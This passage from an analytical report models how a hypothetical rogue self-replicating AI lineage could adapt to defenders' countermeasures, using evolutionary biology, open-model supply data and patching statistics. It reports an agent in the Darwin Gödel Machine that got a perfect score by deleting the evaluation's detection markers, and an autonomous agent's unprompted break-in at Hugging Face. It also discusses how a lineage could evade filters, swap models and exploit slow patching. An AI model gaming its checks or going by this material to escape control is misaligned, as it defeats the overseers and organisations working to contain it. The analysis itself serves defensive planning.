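The economists Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, use that case to introduce a mathematical comparison of blind and directed adaptation. In their model, copies choose between two actions, and only one succeeds in each generation. Action *a* succeeds with probability *p*, and each copy chooses it with probability *f*. Copies that choose correctly leave successors and the rest leave none. If every copy chose action *a*, the lineage would die out the first time that action failed, so a lineage does best in the long run when it mixes the two actions, with *f* equal to *p*.

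Lo and Zhao call the growth that a lineage loses by behaving differently its growth regret:

growth regret = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − f)].

Regret is zero when f = p. If a succeeds 60 per cent of the time but copies choose it only 40 per cent of the time, regret is 0.081, so the lineage grows by about 8 per cent less per generation than it could.

In their main example, p changes from 0.4 to 0.6, and one copy in 10,000 already has the right behaviour for the new conditions. The rest can adapt in one of three ways:

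- In Darwinian adaptation, each copy keeps the behaviour it inherited, and the population improves only as the well-adapted copies outgrow the others.
- With inherited learning, which Lo and Zhao call Lamarckian, each generation also closes a fixed fraction of the gap between its behaviour and the best one, then passes on the result. They set this fraction, λ, at 10 per cent.
- In agent-directed adaptation, copies also generate n variants of their behaviour in each generation, and an evaluator picks the best before learning begins. Each variant closes a random part of the gap, up to a maximum fraction ρ, here 50 per cent.

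The table gives the average time for the population's regret to fall to 1 per cent of its starting value, converted to days at the worm's rate.

| How the population adapts | Generations | Days at 33 hours per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 | 199 |
| Inherited learning | 22 | 30 |
| Agent-directed, one variant per generation | 6.2 | 9 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants per generation | 3.9 | 5 |

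Like a sweep, adaptation in the Darwinian population is slow because well-adapted copies start out rare. The time it takes grows with the logarithm of their rarity, and if there are none at the start, the population never adapts. A population that learns doesn't need any well-adapted copies to begin with, because its other copies can improve themselves.

Learning has to be fast enough to help, however. Lo and Zhao prove that agent-directed adaptation is fastest in the long run, followed by inherited learning and then Darwinian adaptation, if λ is greater than 1 − e^(−Δ), where Δ is the growth regret of the old behaviour. In the example this threshold is 7.8 per cent, just below the chosen value of 10 per cent. With λ at 1 per cent, inherited learning took 223 generations, compared with 145 without learning. Slow learning improves the badly adapted copies just enough that the better ones take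 longer to replace them.

### What more variants buy

The benefit of testing more variants depends on how much a single variant can achieve. If one variant could in principle close the whole gap (ρ = 1), testing n of them adds 2 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) to the long-run rate at which regret declines. For large n this grows as about 2 ln n, so going from 100 variants to 10,000 would less than double the gain.

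On harder problems, where a variant can close at most a fraction ρ of the gap, the gain cannot exceed −2 ln(1 − ρ). For ρ = 0.5 this ceiling is 1.39, and a single variant already provides 0.61. In the table, ten variants therefore save only 2.3 generations compared with one.

Even that saving assumes that copies can test their variants at the same time. If they test them one after another and each test lengthens the generation by 5 per cent, testing five variants is fastest, taking as long as 5.1 ordinary generations, compared with 6.5 for one variant and 5.9 for ten. Lo and Zhao find that an agent trying to keep its costs down should test fewer variants on harder problems, and none if each variant can achieve very little.

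### Adapting to the wrong target

All these results assume that the evaluator correctly identifies the best variant. Lo and Zhao also consider a faulty evaluator that ranks a different behaviour above the one that succeeds in the environment. The copies then approach the wrong behaviour exactly as fast as they would have approached the right one, and testing more variants only gets them there sooner. Their scores keep improving, but part of their growth regret remains.

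Lo and Zhao give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, where AI agents rewrite their own code and keep the changes that score well. One agent was supposed to stop reporting tool use that had never happened. It got a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluation used to detect such reports. A rogue lineage could make a similar mistake if it tested variants against an old copy of a security filter. It would get better at passing a filter that defenders had already replaced.

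Natural selection can correct the error if some copies still behave correctly, because these leave more successors whatever the evaluator prefers. But this may take a long time when the error is small. If the best value of f is 0.6 and the evaluator favours 0.55, the correct copies would have a growth advantage of about 0.5 per cent per generation. Starting from one in 10,000, they would need about 1,800 generations to reach half the population, or almost seven years at the worm's rate.

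### What the comparison leaves out

Lo and Zhao exclude mutation, so their Darwinian population can only spread behaviours that some members already have. The model is therefore a poor guide to how a lineage would fare when no existing behaviour works and a new variant has to arise. They also treat the population as so large that chance never eliminates a variant, which means population size (N) has no effect in the model.

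Other simplifications make the agents adapt faster in the model than they would in reality. Every variant in the basic model moves in the right direction, though by an uncertain amount, whereas many real changes would do nothing or cause harm. Conditions also change only once, so no defender responds to what the copies do. But the model holds λ, ρ and n fixed, and a real lineage might get better at learning and searching over time, which would make it adapt faster than the model predicts.

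Lo and Zhao assume an external evaluator that compares variants without risk to the copies, which is probably the assumption least likely to hold for a rogue lineage. A lineage trying to get past a new defence might have no accurate replica of it to practise on. It would then have to test variants on machines that use the defence, and with each failed attempt it could lose a copy or show defenders where to look.

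## How much useful diversity exists before selection begins?

Lo and Zhao's Darwinian population could adapt only because one copy in 10,000 already behaved correctly when conditions changed. Biologists use the term "standing variation" for heritable differences that exist before a new threat arrives. AI developers have put an enormous amount of it online, as more than three million downloadable models. A lineage that grew from a single copy would carry almost none of this variation, so how fast it adapts could depend heavily on whether it can obtain other models.

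### Why existing variants give a head start

Malaria parasites sometimes become resistant to a new drug within a year of its introduction, and sometimes much later or never. *Models of adaptation and speciation* (Pennings, 2007) gives the example of a one-letter change in one gene that partly protects the parasite against the drug pyrimethamine. If some parasites already have the change, selection favours them as soon as patients take the drug, but if none do, this protection can't spread until the change arises.

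An existing variant may also be present in many individuals, which makes it less likely to be lost by chance. Pennings calculates that a single copy of a variant with a 10 per cent advantage has an 18 per cent chance of lasting if each parent leaves either no offspring or two. The chance falls to 6 per cent if parents leave either none or four, with the same average number of offspring. Reproduction in an AI lineage might well be this uneven, because a copy on a well-connected machine could leave many successors while most copies leave none.

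In a lineage of 100,000 copies, a variant with a 10 per cent advantage that starts as a single copy takes about 115 generations, or 158 days at the worm's pace, to reach half the population. If one copy in 100 already has the variant, it takes 46 generations, or 63 days. Defenders who deploy a new countermeasure every 30 days could deploy five in the first case and two in the second.

The head start improves a variant's chance of surviving even more than it speeds up its spread. A variant carried by only one copy will probably die out by chance, but one with this advantage that starts with 1,000 copies has a negligible chance of losing them all.

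### How likely is the right variant to be there already?

Hermisson and Pennings (2005), in *Soft sweeps*, worked out the probability that a population adapts from standing variation. Their formula is for organisms with two versions of each gene. For a population whose members carry only one version, it becomes

P = 1 − (1 + A)^(−2Nμ), where A = 2Ns ÷ (2Nd + 1).

Here N is the number of copies, μ is the rate at which each copy produces this particular variant, s is the variant's advantage under the new conditions, and d is its disadvantage under the old ones. A larger d lowers P because the variant will have been rarer before conditions changed.

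The table assumes 100,000 copies, a 10 per cent advantage, and one copy in a million producing the variant. The third column shows how long new variants would take to give the population the same chance of success.

| Disadvantage before the change | Chance of adapting from existing copies | Equivalent wait for new variants | Successes with more than one origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 99 generations | 68% |
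| 1 per cent | 38% | 24 generations | 22% |
| 10 per cent | 13% | 7 generations | 7% |

At the worm's pace, standing variation therefore saves between ten days and four and a half months of waiting, depending on how harmful the variant used to be. A lineage would gain most from differences that were harmless before a remedy made them useful, such as a choice between two equally good models.

These probabilities apply to old populations. In the simulations that Hermisson and Pennings used to check the formula, each population of 50,000 gene copies evolved for 150,000 generations before conditions changed. The worm would take about 565 years to go through that many generations. Variants that are harmful before the change reach a steady frequency much sooner because selection keeps removing them, but no young lineage that relies on its own accidental changes can reach the 86 per cent in the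 first row.

### One origin or several

The last column of the table matters for what defenders can do next. In a hard sweep, every survivor descends from one copy of the useful variant. Whatever else that copy carried spreads with it, so the population ends up nearly uniform. In a soft sweep, the survivors descend from several copies of the variant. If these copies all inherited it from a recent ancestor, they are probably still much alike, but the variant may instead have arisen several times in unrelated copies.

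Suppose a filter stops every copy in a lineage except those with a particular instruction in their notes. If the instruction arose once, the survivors probably all run the same model and have the same notes otherwise, and defenders can base their next remedy on any of these shared features. If it arose separately in copies running three different models, a remedy that works on one model may not affect the copies running the other two.

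*Why Soft Sweeps from Standing Genetic Variation are More Likely* (Methods Blog, 2017) points out that sweeps from standing variation are not always soft. They are likely to be soft when the whole population produces the variant often, or when changes in several different places would have the same effect. Researchers dispute how common soft sweeps are in nature. *On the unfounded enthusiasm for soft selective sweeps II* (Harris, Sackman and Jensen, 2018) re-examined three studies that had reported them in humans, fruit flies and HIV, and found that the methods often identified soft sweeps where there had been none. The dispute is about how to interpret the genetic traces, so it does not undermine the calculation above.

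In a large enough population, the distinction between existing and new variants almost disappears. *Evidence that Adaptation in Drosophila Is Not Limited by Mutation* argues that fruit flies may be so numerous that almost every one-letter change to their DNA exists in some fly at any given time. Adaptations that need several changes can then form without each change first spreading through the population. At the rate in the table, an AI lineage of 100,000 copies would be far from this point, producing the variant only once every ten generations.

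### Three million models, a few families

Most open-weight models are available from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish or download them. Its *Models* page listed 3,192,960 in October 2026. Most of these are obscure or closely related to one another, so a lineage has fewer distinct ways to survive countermeasures than there are models.

According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), 85.6 per cent of models have had fewer than 200 downloads, while 1.5 per cent (about 44,000) account for 99.2 per cent of all downloads. Many of the popular models could not run an agent. Models with under a billion parameters make up 83 per cent of downloads, and one of the most popular only converts text into numbers for uses such as search. A far more selective list, Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, had 817 models from 270 organisations.

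Most derivatives come from a few base models. In August 2026, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, and 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026) put the number above 170,000 by the end of November. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Google's models had 82,506. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* reports that fine-tuned models became more concentrated in 2025 around the base models of five organisations, even though many more organisations were releasing models. Its analysis excludes derivatives with five downloads or fewer.

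Many derivatives are quantised versions, which store each parameter with fewer bits so that the model fits into less memory. The AI Wire reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format popular for running models on ordinary computers. Quantisation determines which machines can host a copy of a lineage. It probably gives the lineage little protection against a remedy aimed at the model's behaviour, although theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* advises companies to test quantised versions separately because their behaviour and security may differ from the original's.

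Model family trees suggest that derivatives vary less than their number implies. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations, but 13 of its 18 direct offspring were quantised versions, and only two of the 18 had offspring of their own. Across the site, models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled one another more than they resembled the parent. Random changes would produce the opposite pattern, so developers seem to be changing their models in similar directions.

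Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance in the models' published descriptions, which cover things like licence, language and intended task. About 15 per cent of derivatives had a different licence from their parent and 23 per cent a different task. A new licence does not affect whether a copy survives on a captured machine, though a new task might. The diversity that matters here is in how the models would respond to a security remedy, which nobody has measured. The number of effectively different models could be anywhere from a handful, if a remedy exploits something common to a whole family, to thousands, if it depends on details that fine-tuning changes.

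Scaffolds are harder to count. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites more than five million AI-related projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in late 2025, but most of these are presumably not agent scaffolds. Traffic to Hugging Face suggests how quickly preferences change. The AI Wire reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounted for 67.8 per cent of the agent traffic in April 2026, 6.4 per cent in May and 44.4 per cent in July. Nearly a quarter of July's traffic came from scaffolds that Hugging Face had not yet identified. Developers chose these tools for ordinary work, so the figures show only that the supply is varied and that people switch easily.

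### What a single lineage starts with

All this variety is outside the lineage. Guan and colleagues released their worm from a single attacker machine, and its copies all used the same model. A lineage that begins this way has no standing variation at first.

A rogue AI lineage would not accumulate much useful diversity by accident. Growing from one copy to 1,000 without losses takes 999 acts of copying. If one in a million of these produces a variant that can resist a future countermeasure, the chance that any copy has it is about 0.1 per cent. At 100,000 copies, the chance is about 10 per cent. Copies that edit their own notes would diverge much faster, but they would still share the same model and its weaknesses.

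People keep adding to the public supply. Developers published 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, according to Hugging Face's August report, as quoted by Constellation Research. That is 250 to 290 per worm generation. If one copy in 100,000 produces a useful variant, a lineage of 1,000 copies would average one every 100 generations. Even if only one new derivative in 1,000 were useful to the lineage, the public would supply useful variants more than 20 times as fast.

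### Borrowing instead of waiting

Bacteria also get useful variation through horizontal gene transfer, in which a bacterium acquires DNA from something other than its parent. It may take up loose DNA from its surroundings, receive some from a virus, or get a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, directly from another bacterium, which can belong to a different species. Resistance genes are far older than the medical use of antibiotics, and one plasmid can carry resistance to several antibiotics. A bacterium that receives such a plasmid can become resistant without waiting for the right mutations.

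An AI lineage could do something similar by downloading a model or exchanging scripts and notes with unrelated agents. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* mentions model substitution as one way a capable system might make itself easier to deploy. Developers also merge two or more models by combining their weights. Laufer and colleagues liken this to sexual reproduction and find it much rarer than other ways of making derivative models.

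The comparison with bacteria understates what an AI lineage could do. An agent could replace its entire model and keep only its notes, whereas a bacterium that acquires a plasmid keeps nearly all its old genes. The agent could also choose components for what they do, which bacteria can't do when they pick up DNA. If every copy downloaded the same useful component, the 63 or 158 days in the example above would shrink to the time the copies needed to find it, download it and get it working.

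For a rogue AI agent, the slow part of adapting may be finding useful components among those it can download. A resistance gene on a plasmid has usually already helped another bacterium survive the same drug. Developers, however, select models for coding, conversation and low running costs, so a model's popularity doesn't show that it can survive attempts to remove it. The agent would also have to test what it downloads, because components may be incompatible. For example, instructions written for one model can fail on another.

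### Common descent as a weakness

Diversity protects a lineage best against a single remedy. Suppose copies leave an average of 1.2 surviving successors each, and defenders find a remedy that stops every copy running one model family but affects no others. A lineage split evenly among five families loses a fifth of its members and regains its former size in a little over one generation, or about 40 hours at the worm's pace. If 95 per cent of copies belong to the vulnerable family, recovery takes 16 generations, or about 23 days, and if all of them do, the lineage dies out.

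A lineage drawn from today's popular models could easily be closer to the second or third case than to the first, because so many derivatives share a few ancestors. Defenders might exploit this by looking for flaws that fine-tuning and quantisation leave in place, but they would also need to know which copies are related. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tests a method for working this out on five family trees of seven to nine models each. The trees are small, and none mixes base models.

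Model hubs offer another point of control over lineages that depend on downloads. Hugging Face could remove a model or restrict automated access to it. This would do little against copies that already pass the weights on to their successors, and Alibaba also distributes Qwen through its own site, ModelScope. Hubs also have to protect themselves. According to The AI Wire, an autonomous agent carried out a prolonged break-in at Hugging Face without anyone telling it to, and the company knows of no earlier case.

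API providers, the companies that run models for customers over the internet, have more direct control over agents that use their services. They can close an account and stop every copy that depends on it. This works best while only a few companies offer models good enough for the job. According to 凤凰网, open models reach similar scores on some benchmarks two to five months after the best closed ones, so a provider can expect to control a new ability for roughly that long.

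A lineage could also lose its diversity by adapting too efficiently. If copies share what they learn and all switch to whichever model works best, a lineage that used five model families soon uses one. The lineage would adapt in days instead of months, but a countermeasure against that model could then stop every copy.

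## Does adaptation slow down as a lineage improves?

Real populations adapt more slowly as they improve. Desai and Fisher's formulas leave out this slowdown because they give every useful change the same advantage, so a population of constant size would keep improving at the same speed forever. The longest experiment on this follows bacteria that have lived in the same conditions since 1988. They gained about 37 per cent in fitness over their first 5,000 generations, but about 1 per cent between generations 45,000 and 50,000. AI agents that rewrite their own code also tend to level off, sometimes within 100 rounds. In both cases, a change in conditions can start rapid improvement again.

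### Twelve flasks of bacteria

The biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from almost identical ancestors. Every day, researchers move 1 per cent of each population into a flask of fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold on a small amount of glucose. This growth takes about 6.6 doublings, or generations, a day. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze samples, which Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025) describes as a fossil record that scientists can bring back to life.

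Barrick (2025) reported in *Return of the coli* that a colleague had frozen the experiment's 82,500th generation in November 2025. If the daily transfers have continued without a break, the count is now about 85,000. An AI lineage reproducing every 33 hours, as Guan and colleagues' worm did, would take about 320 years to reach 85,000 generations.

To measure fitness, the researchers put evolved bacteria and their thawed ancestors in the same flask and compare how fast each grows. A fitness of 1.37 means the evolved bacteria grow 37 per cent faster than the ancestor during this competition. They can still do worse alone. *The stagnation paradox* reports that evolved populations produced fewer cells than the ancestor when each had its own flask.

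The same could happen in an AI lineage. Copies that get better at reaching free machines before other copies do would have higher fitness in this sense, but the lineage as a whole might not become larger or harder to remove.

### Slowing without a ceiling

In 2013 Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. Both slow down, but only one has an upper limit. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the fitted values, where w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is time in generations:

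power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

hyperbola: w = 1 + 0.7007t ÷ (t + 4,431)

The table shows how much fitness rises over four periods of equal length according to each curve.

| Generations | Gain, power law | Gain, hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5,000 | 36.6% | 37.1% |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 6.6% | 8.3% |
| 20,000 to 25,000 | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| 45,000 to 50,000 | 1.0% | 0.4% |

Under the hyperbola, fitness can never exceed 1.70 times the ancestor's. The power law lets it rise without limit, but more and more slowly. After the first few thousand generations, each doubling of the time elapsed raises fitness by about 7 per cent, so the bacteria gain about 7 per cent between generations 5,000 and 10,000, another 7 per cent by generation 20,000, and another by 40,000. At this rate they would be twice as fit as their ancestor after 286,000 generations, or about 119 years, and three times as fit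 after more than 8,000 years.

Lenski and colleagues tested the two curves on new data from more than 1,100 competitions between bacteria from nine of the populations and a common rival. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, fitness rose by 5.1 per cent, more than either the 3.9 per cent predicted by the power law or the 1.3 per cent predicted by the hyperbola.

Their genetic change shows less sign of slowing. In a 2017 study, Good and colleagues sequenced all twelve populations and found that new mutations were still spreading after 60,000 generations. *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, a review of such work, reports that every population was still adapting after 61,500. How often a rogue lineage's code changes may therefore be a poor measure of its progress, since a lineage can keep changing quickly while gaining very little.

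### Why later changes are worth less

One explanation for the slowing is diminishing-returns epistasis, in which the same mutation helps a fit strain less than an unfit one. (Epistasis means that a mutation's effect depends on which others are present.) Khan and colleagues (2011), in *Negative Epistasis Between Beneficial Mutations in an Evolving Bacterial Population*, studied the first five mutations to take over an *E. coli* population. Combined mutations generally helped less than expected from their separate effects, and the shortfall grew with the expected benefit. Interactions involving one of the five mutations showed the opposite pattern.

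*Diminishing Returns Epistasis Among Beneficial Mutations Decelerates Adaptation* (Chou, Chiu and colleagues, 2011) reports a likely reason for the slowdown, found in a different bacterium. The researchers had made the bacterium depend for growth on a foreign set of chemical reactions, which also deformed its cells. Three of the four useful mutations they studied reduced the deformity, and all three helped less in fitter strains. Once one mutation has repaired most of the damage, the next has less to repair. An AI lineage might see the same diminishing returns when it reduces failed installations. If one change to the notes prevents 80 per cent of the failures, an equally effective second change, which prevents 80 per cent of the rest, removes only 16 per cent of the original number.

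*Global Epistasis Makes Adaptation Predictable Despite Sequence-Level Stochasticity* (Kryazhimskiy, Rice and colleagues, 2014) reports the broadest test. The researchers founded ten yeast populations from each of 64 related strains of differing fitness and let all 640 evolve for 500 generations. Fitness rose by 6.6 per cent on average, and the least fit strains gained most. A founding strain's fitness explained 46 per cent of the variation in its descendants' gains, while its particular mutations explained only another 4 per cent.

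The fitter strains apparently gained less because each mutation helped them less. Their descendants picked up as many mutations as those of the less fit strains, so a shortage of useful mutations doesn't seem to explain the difference. To check this, Kryazhimskiy and colleagues disabled three genes, one at a time, in strains across the range of fitness. Losing any one of them helped the less fit strains but made almost no difference to strains about 8 per cent fitter than the common ancestor.

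A slowing curve is weak evidence for diminishing returns on its own. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) shows that models in which mutations do not affect one another can produce a similar curve, because a population that uses up its best mutations first will slow down even if the remaining ones keep their full value. Direct measurements are more informative. *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution* (Couce, Limdi and colleagues, 2024) reports them for mutations in every gene of Lenski's bacteria. Over 50,000 generations, the share of harmful mutations hardly changed, while the supply of strongly beneficial ones fell sharply.

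### An improvement that took 31,000 generations

The flasks have always contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, some bacteria in one of the twelve populations began to eat it, a change that no smooth curve would have predicted. Their descendants dominated the flask by generation 33,000, and it became visibly cloudier with cells.

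Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, investigated why citrate use took so long to evolve. They gave bacteria from different times in the population's history the mutation that first made citrate usable. When the mutation first appeared, it raised fitness by only about 2 per cent, because the early citrate eaters could use just a small part of the supply. It would probably have raised the original ancestor's fitness by about 1 per cent, although this was close to the method's detection limit. In between, however, the mutation harmed 11 of the 23 strains tested, reducing the fitness of five by more than 20 per cent.

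Early in the experiment, bacteria with much larger improvements would have driven out any with an advantage of only 1 or 2 per cent (the clonal interference described earlier). The slowdown made the breakthrough more likely because competition had eased by the time the first citrate eaters appeared, so they survived long enough to acquire the further mutations that made citrate a rich food.

If an AI lineage behaved similarly, defenders could not assume that one that had stopped improving would not start again. Its members might have more time to develop a trait that was nearly useless at first. However, eleven of Lenski's twelve populations have never evolved the ability to grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen.

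### When the target moves

Lenski's bacteria have had the same food and temperature throughout the experiment. People would keep changing a rogue AI lineage's conditions, and each new patch or filter could make different adaptations useful.

Plucain, Suau and colleagues (2016), in *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*, studied such a change by letting 16 populations of *E. coli* evolve in four environments for 1,000 generations, then moving them all to a fifth for another 1,000. Fitness rose again in the new environment, but the gains depended on where the bacteria had lived before. Populations previously fed acetate improved more than some others that had started the second stage about equally fit. Current fitness was a poorer predictor of improvement among these populations with different histories than it was in the yeast experiment.

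Diminishing returns seem to work much the same way in different environments. Ardell, Martsul and colleagues (2024), in *Environment-independent distribution of mutational effects emerges from microscopic epistasis*, measured about 100 mutations in 42 yeast strains and six environments. As strains became fitter, mutations lost value at nearly the same rate in every environment. The environments differed in the level of fitness at which most mutations switched from helping to harming. By analogy, a countermeasure that left a lineage far below that level would give it many more ways to improve.

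In Lo and Zhao's model, the growth that copies lose is approximately proportional to the square of their distance from the best behaviour. In the earlier example, copies that chose an action 40 per cent of the time instead of the ideal 60 lost about 8.1 per cent of their growth per generation. Moving halfway to the ideal, to 50 per cent, reduces the loss to about 2.0 per cent, and moving halfway again, to 55 per cent, reduces it to about 0.5 per cent. The first move saves about 6.1 percentage points and the second only 1.5, although each closes half the remaining gap.

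If defenders then change the conditions so that the best figure becomes 40 per cent, copies at 55 per cent lose 4.5 per cent instead of 0.5. Their next move halfway to the target saves 3.4 points, compared with 0.4 if nothing had changed. The lineage is improving quickly again, but only because the countermeasure has made it worse off. A countermeasure can therefore have worked even if the lineage adapts rapidly afterwards, and it is more useful to compare how well the lineage is doing with how well it was doing before the countermeasure.

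Even without new countermeasures, a lineage that adapted like Lenski's bacteria would take a while to slow down. On the fitted power law, the rate of improvement halves after 194 generations, or nine months at the worm's pace, and falls to a tenth after about 1,750 generations, or six and a half years. Defenders who changed their methods every month would hardly notice any slowing between changes. The bacterial figures are only a guide, since AI lineages would have different population sizes and sources of variation.

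### Do self-improving agents level off?

Wiser (2015) found that the power law also fits adaptation in Avida, a software system in which small self-copying programs mutate and compete. It held in both the simplest and the most complex environments he studied. But Avida depends on random mutation, so AI agents that design their own changes might follow a different curve.

*Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026) compares eight AI-driven methods over 100 rounds of trying to make a small program run in fewer processor cycles. Two of the methods, OpenEvolve and HyperAgents, tended to level off once their way of choosing and altering candidates stopped producing useful ones. Coding agents that worked on the problem directly often made large gains early, then gave up when progress became difficult.

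The paper's method, AEvo, adds another agent that watches the search and can rewrite its procedure when progress stalls. AEvo's performance rose again after plateaus, and the researchers extended one run to 200 rounds. This is some evidence that an agent can postpone the slowdown by changing how it looks for improvements. It comes from one task and from the developers of the winning method, so it gives little indication of how long the slowdown can be postponed.

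*Hyperagents* (2026) introduced one of the methods whose progress flattened, and it aimed to solve much the same problem. It argues that the Darwin Gödel Machine and similar systems are limited because people design the improvement procedure and then leave it fixed. A hyperagent can revise that procedure too, but its progress still tended to flatten on the processor task. This suggests that being able to change the search procedure does not guarantee finding a better one.

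Sharing between lineages may also help. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), a group of agents produces the next group, drawing on what all its members have learned. With the same number of agents, this led to more sustained progress than evolving each lineage separately. The resulting agents scored 71.0 per cent on one benchmark, comparable to the best human-designed systems.

Other agents get worse over time. *CATArena* (2025) had agents revise their programs between rounds of tournaments in games such as bridge and Gomoku. Many dropped sharply in the middle rounds, and some later recovered. The agents often could not tell good changes from bad ones, so they threw away their best versions. Lenski's bacteria are partly protected from this, because fitter variants keep multiplying even if no one identifies them.

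An agent can protect itself from harmful changes by keeping its old version until a new one passes a check. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes ELITE, a procedure that tries several changes in parallel, combines what it learns from those that pass a first check, and keeps the existing agent if the combined version fails a second. ELITE never measures performance on the tasks the agent is meant for. A rogue lineage with no replica of a defence to practise on would similarly have to judge changes without first testing them against that defence.

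These curves are hard to compare directly with the bacterial one. A benchmark score cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it has to flatten eventually even if the agent keeps improving. Going from 80 to 90 per cent adds fewer points than going from 40 to 60, but it halves the agent's failures, while the larger gain removes only a third of them. A round of self-improvement is also not a generation in the sense used here, because the agent doesn't have to find and take over another machine before the next round.

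Most of these agents rewrite the scaffold, the code around a model, without changing the model itself. A lineage whose scaffold had stopped improving could download a stronger model and perhaps start improving again, even if no countermeasure prompted it to.

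## How quickly do defenders detect, patch and take down?

Defenders can put a lineage under new selection only as fast as they can notice it and act. In 2025, intruders in computer networks went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, and organisations took a median of 43 days to finish fixing a flaw that attackers were known to be using. A lineage that reproduced every 33 hours, like Guan and colleagues' worm, would go through about 10 generations in 14 days and 31 in 43 days. But about 9 per cent of flaws known to be exploited stay open with no sign of a fix, and some intruders have stayed hidden for over a year.

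### How long intruders go unnoticed

Dwell time is the number of days between a break-in and its detection. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for the incidents that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers operating inside companies. Intruders using BRICKSTORM, malware that runs on network equipment, went undetected for nearly 400 days in some cases. Victims detected the break-in themselves in 52 per cent of cases and heard about it from someone else in the rest.

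These figures exclude undiscovered break-ins, which makes the median too low. They also exclude households and any organisation that dealt with an incident without calling Mandiant.

It is unclear which figure suits a rogue lineage. Criminals who encrypt a company's files reveal themselves when they demand payment, which keeps their dwell times short. A lineage would have no such reason to reveal itself, although an owner might notice the processor time and electricity it used. In a well-monitored data centre, 14 days may be about right. On a router, 122 days seems more plausible, because Mandiant attributes much of the rise in the median to long intrusions on network-edge devices, which typically lack standard monitoring.

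Late detection also makes diagnosis harder. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days, so if they discover an intruder after 400 days, they can no longer look up how the intruder got in.

### Exploitation often comes before the patch

WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released the patch for the flaw it exploited, so anyone who had patched within a month was safe from it.

That margin no longer exists for many of the flaws attackers use. Kutscher estimates the mean time to exploit at −7 days, so exploitation began, on average, a week before a patch existed. This does not show that most exploitation starts so early, because a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could greatly lower the mean. But installing patches faster cannot protect a machine before a patch exists.

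Patches also close only some of the ways into a system. According to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches*, about 31 per cent of the breaches in the latest annual report from Verizon, the US telecoms company, began with a software flaw. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that software flaws overtook stolen credentials as the most common starting point for the first time in the report's 19 years. More than two-thirds of breaches still began some other way, and a patch would not stop a lineage that logged in with a stolen password.

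### Two-thirds fixed in a month, a tenth never

The best data on patching concern the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The security company Qualys gave Verizon more than a billion records of how its customers dealt with these flaws. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35 per cent of instances (one flaw on one machine) were still open, compared with 27 per cent in 2024. About 9 per cent had no prospect of being closed soon.

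A simple curve fits these two numbers. If 9 per cent of instances stay open indefinitely and the rest close at a steady proportional rate, then

share still open after t days = 0.09 + 0.91 × 2^(−t/15.5).

The half-life of the instances that get fixed is therefore a little over two weeks. On this curve, organisations have fixed 67 per cent of all instances after 30 days, 89 per cent after 90 days and 91 per cent after a year. Only the four-week figure and the 9 per cent left unfixed are measurements. The 90-day and one-year figures assume that this unfixed share never shrinks.

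Abbasi also reports a median of nine days from detecting an instance to closing it, compared with the 43 days in Verizon's report. The figures probably differ because nine days is the time to fix one flaw on one machine, whereas CyberScoop quotes the 43 days as the time for a flaw to be "fully patched". A company with 100 affected machines might fix half of them in nine days and still be looking for the last one a month later. Across more than 13,000 organisations, the median for a full fix had been 32 days a year earlier. The organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the listed flaws, down from 38 per cent. They partly fixed another 58 per cent and left 16 per cent unfixed, according to Blizine (2026).

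Organisations fixed more instances in 2025 than in 2024 but still fell behind. The total number of instances rose from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. Multiplying each total by the share closed after four weeks gives about 216 million fixes in 2024 and 343 million in 2025, an increase of nearly 60 per cent. This backlog helps a lineage whose copies find many different flaws, because each new flaw gives it another way in and adds another patch to the same people's queue, which delays the others.

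Abbasi cites Verizon's suggestion that these figures may reflect a "speed of light" for patching by people. That seems too strong, since the curve improved for two years before it worsened in 2025. Qualys also sells automated patching, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that manual work has reached its limit.

The sample covers only organisations that pay for vulnerability scanning, which are probably better at patching than those that don't. It also ends in October 2025, before Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos, which Computer Weekly says shook up the whole industry. Patching may have become faster or slower since then.

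### Household devices

The Qualys and Verizon records do not cover the television boxes and home routers on which Zhou and Freeman think a lineage might run. Many cheap ones never get a security update, and nearly all of those stay vulnerable until their owners throw them away.

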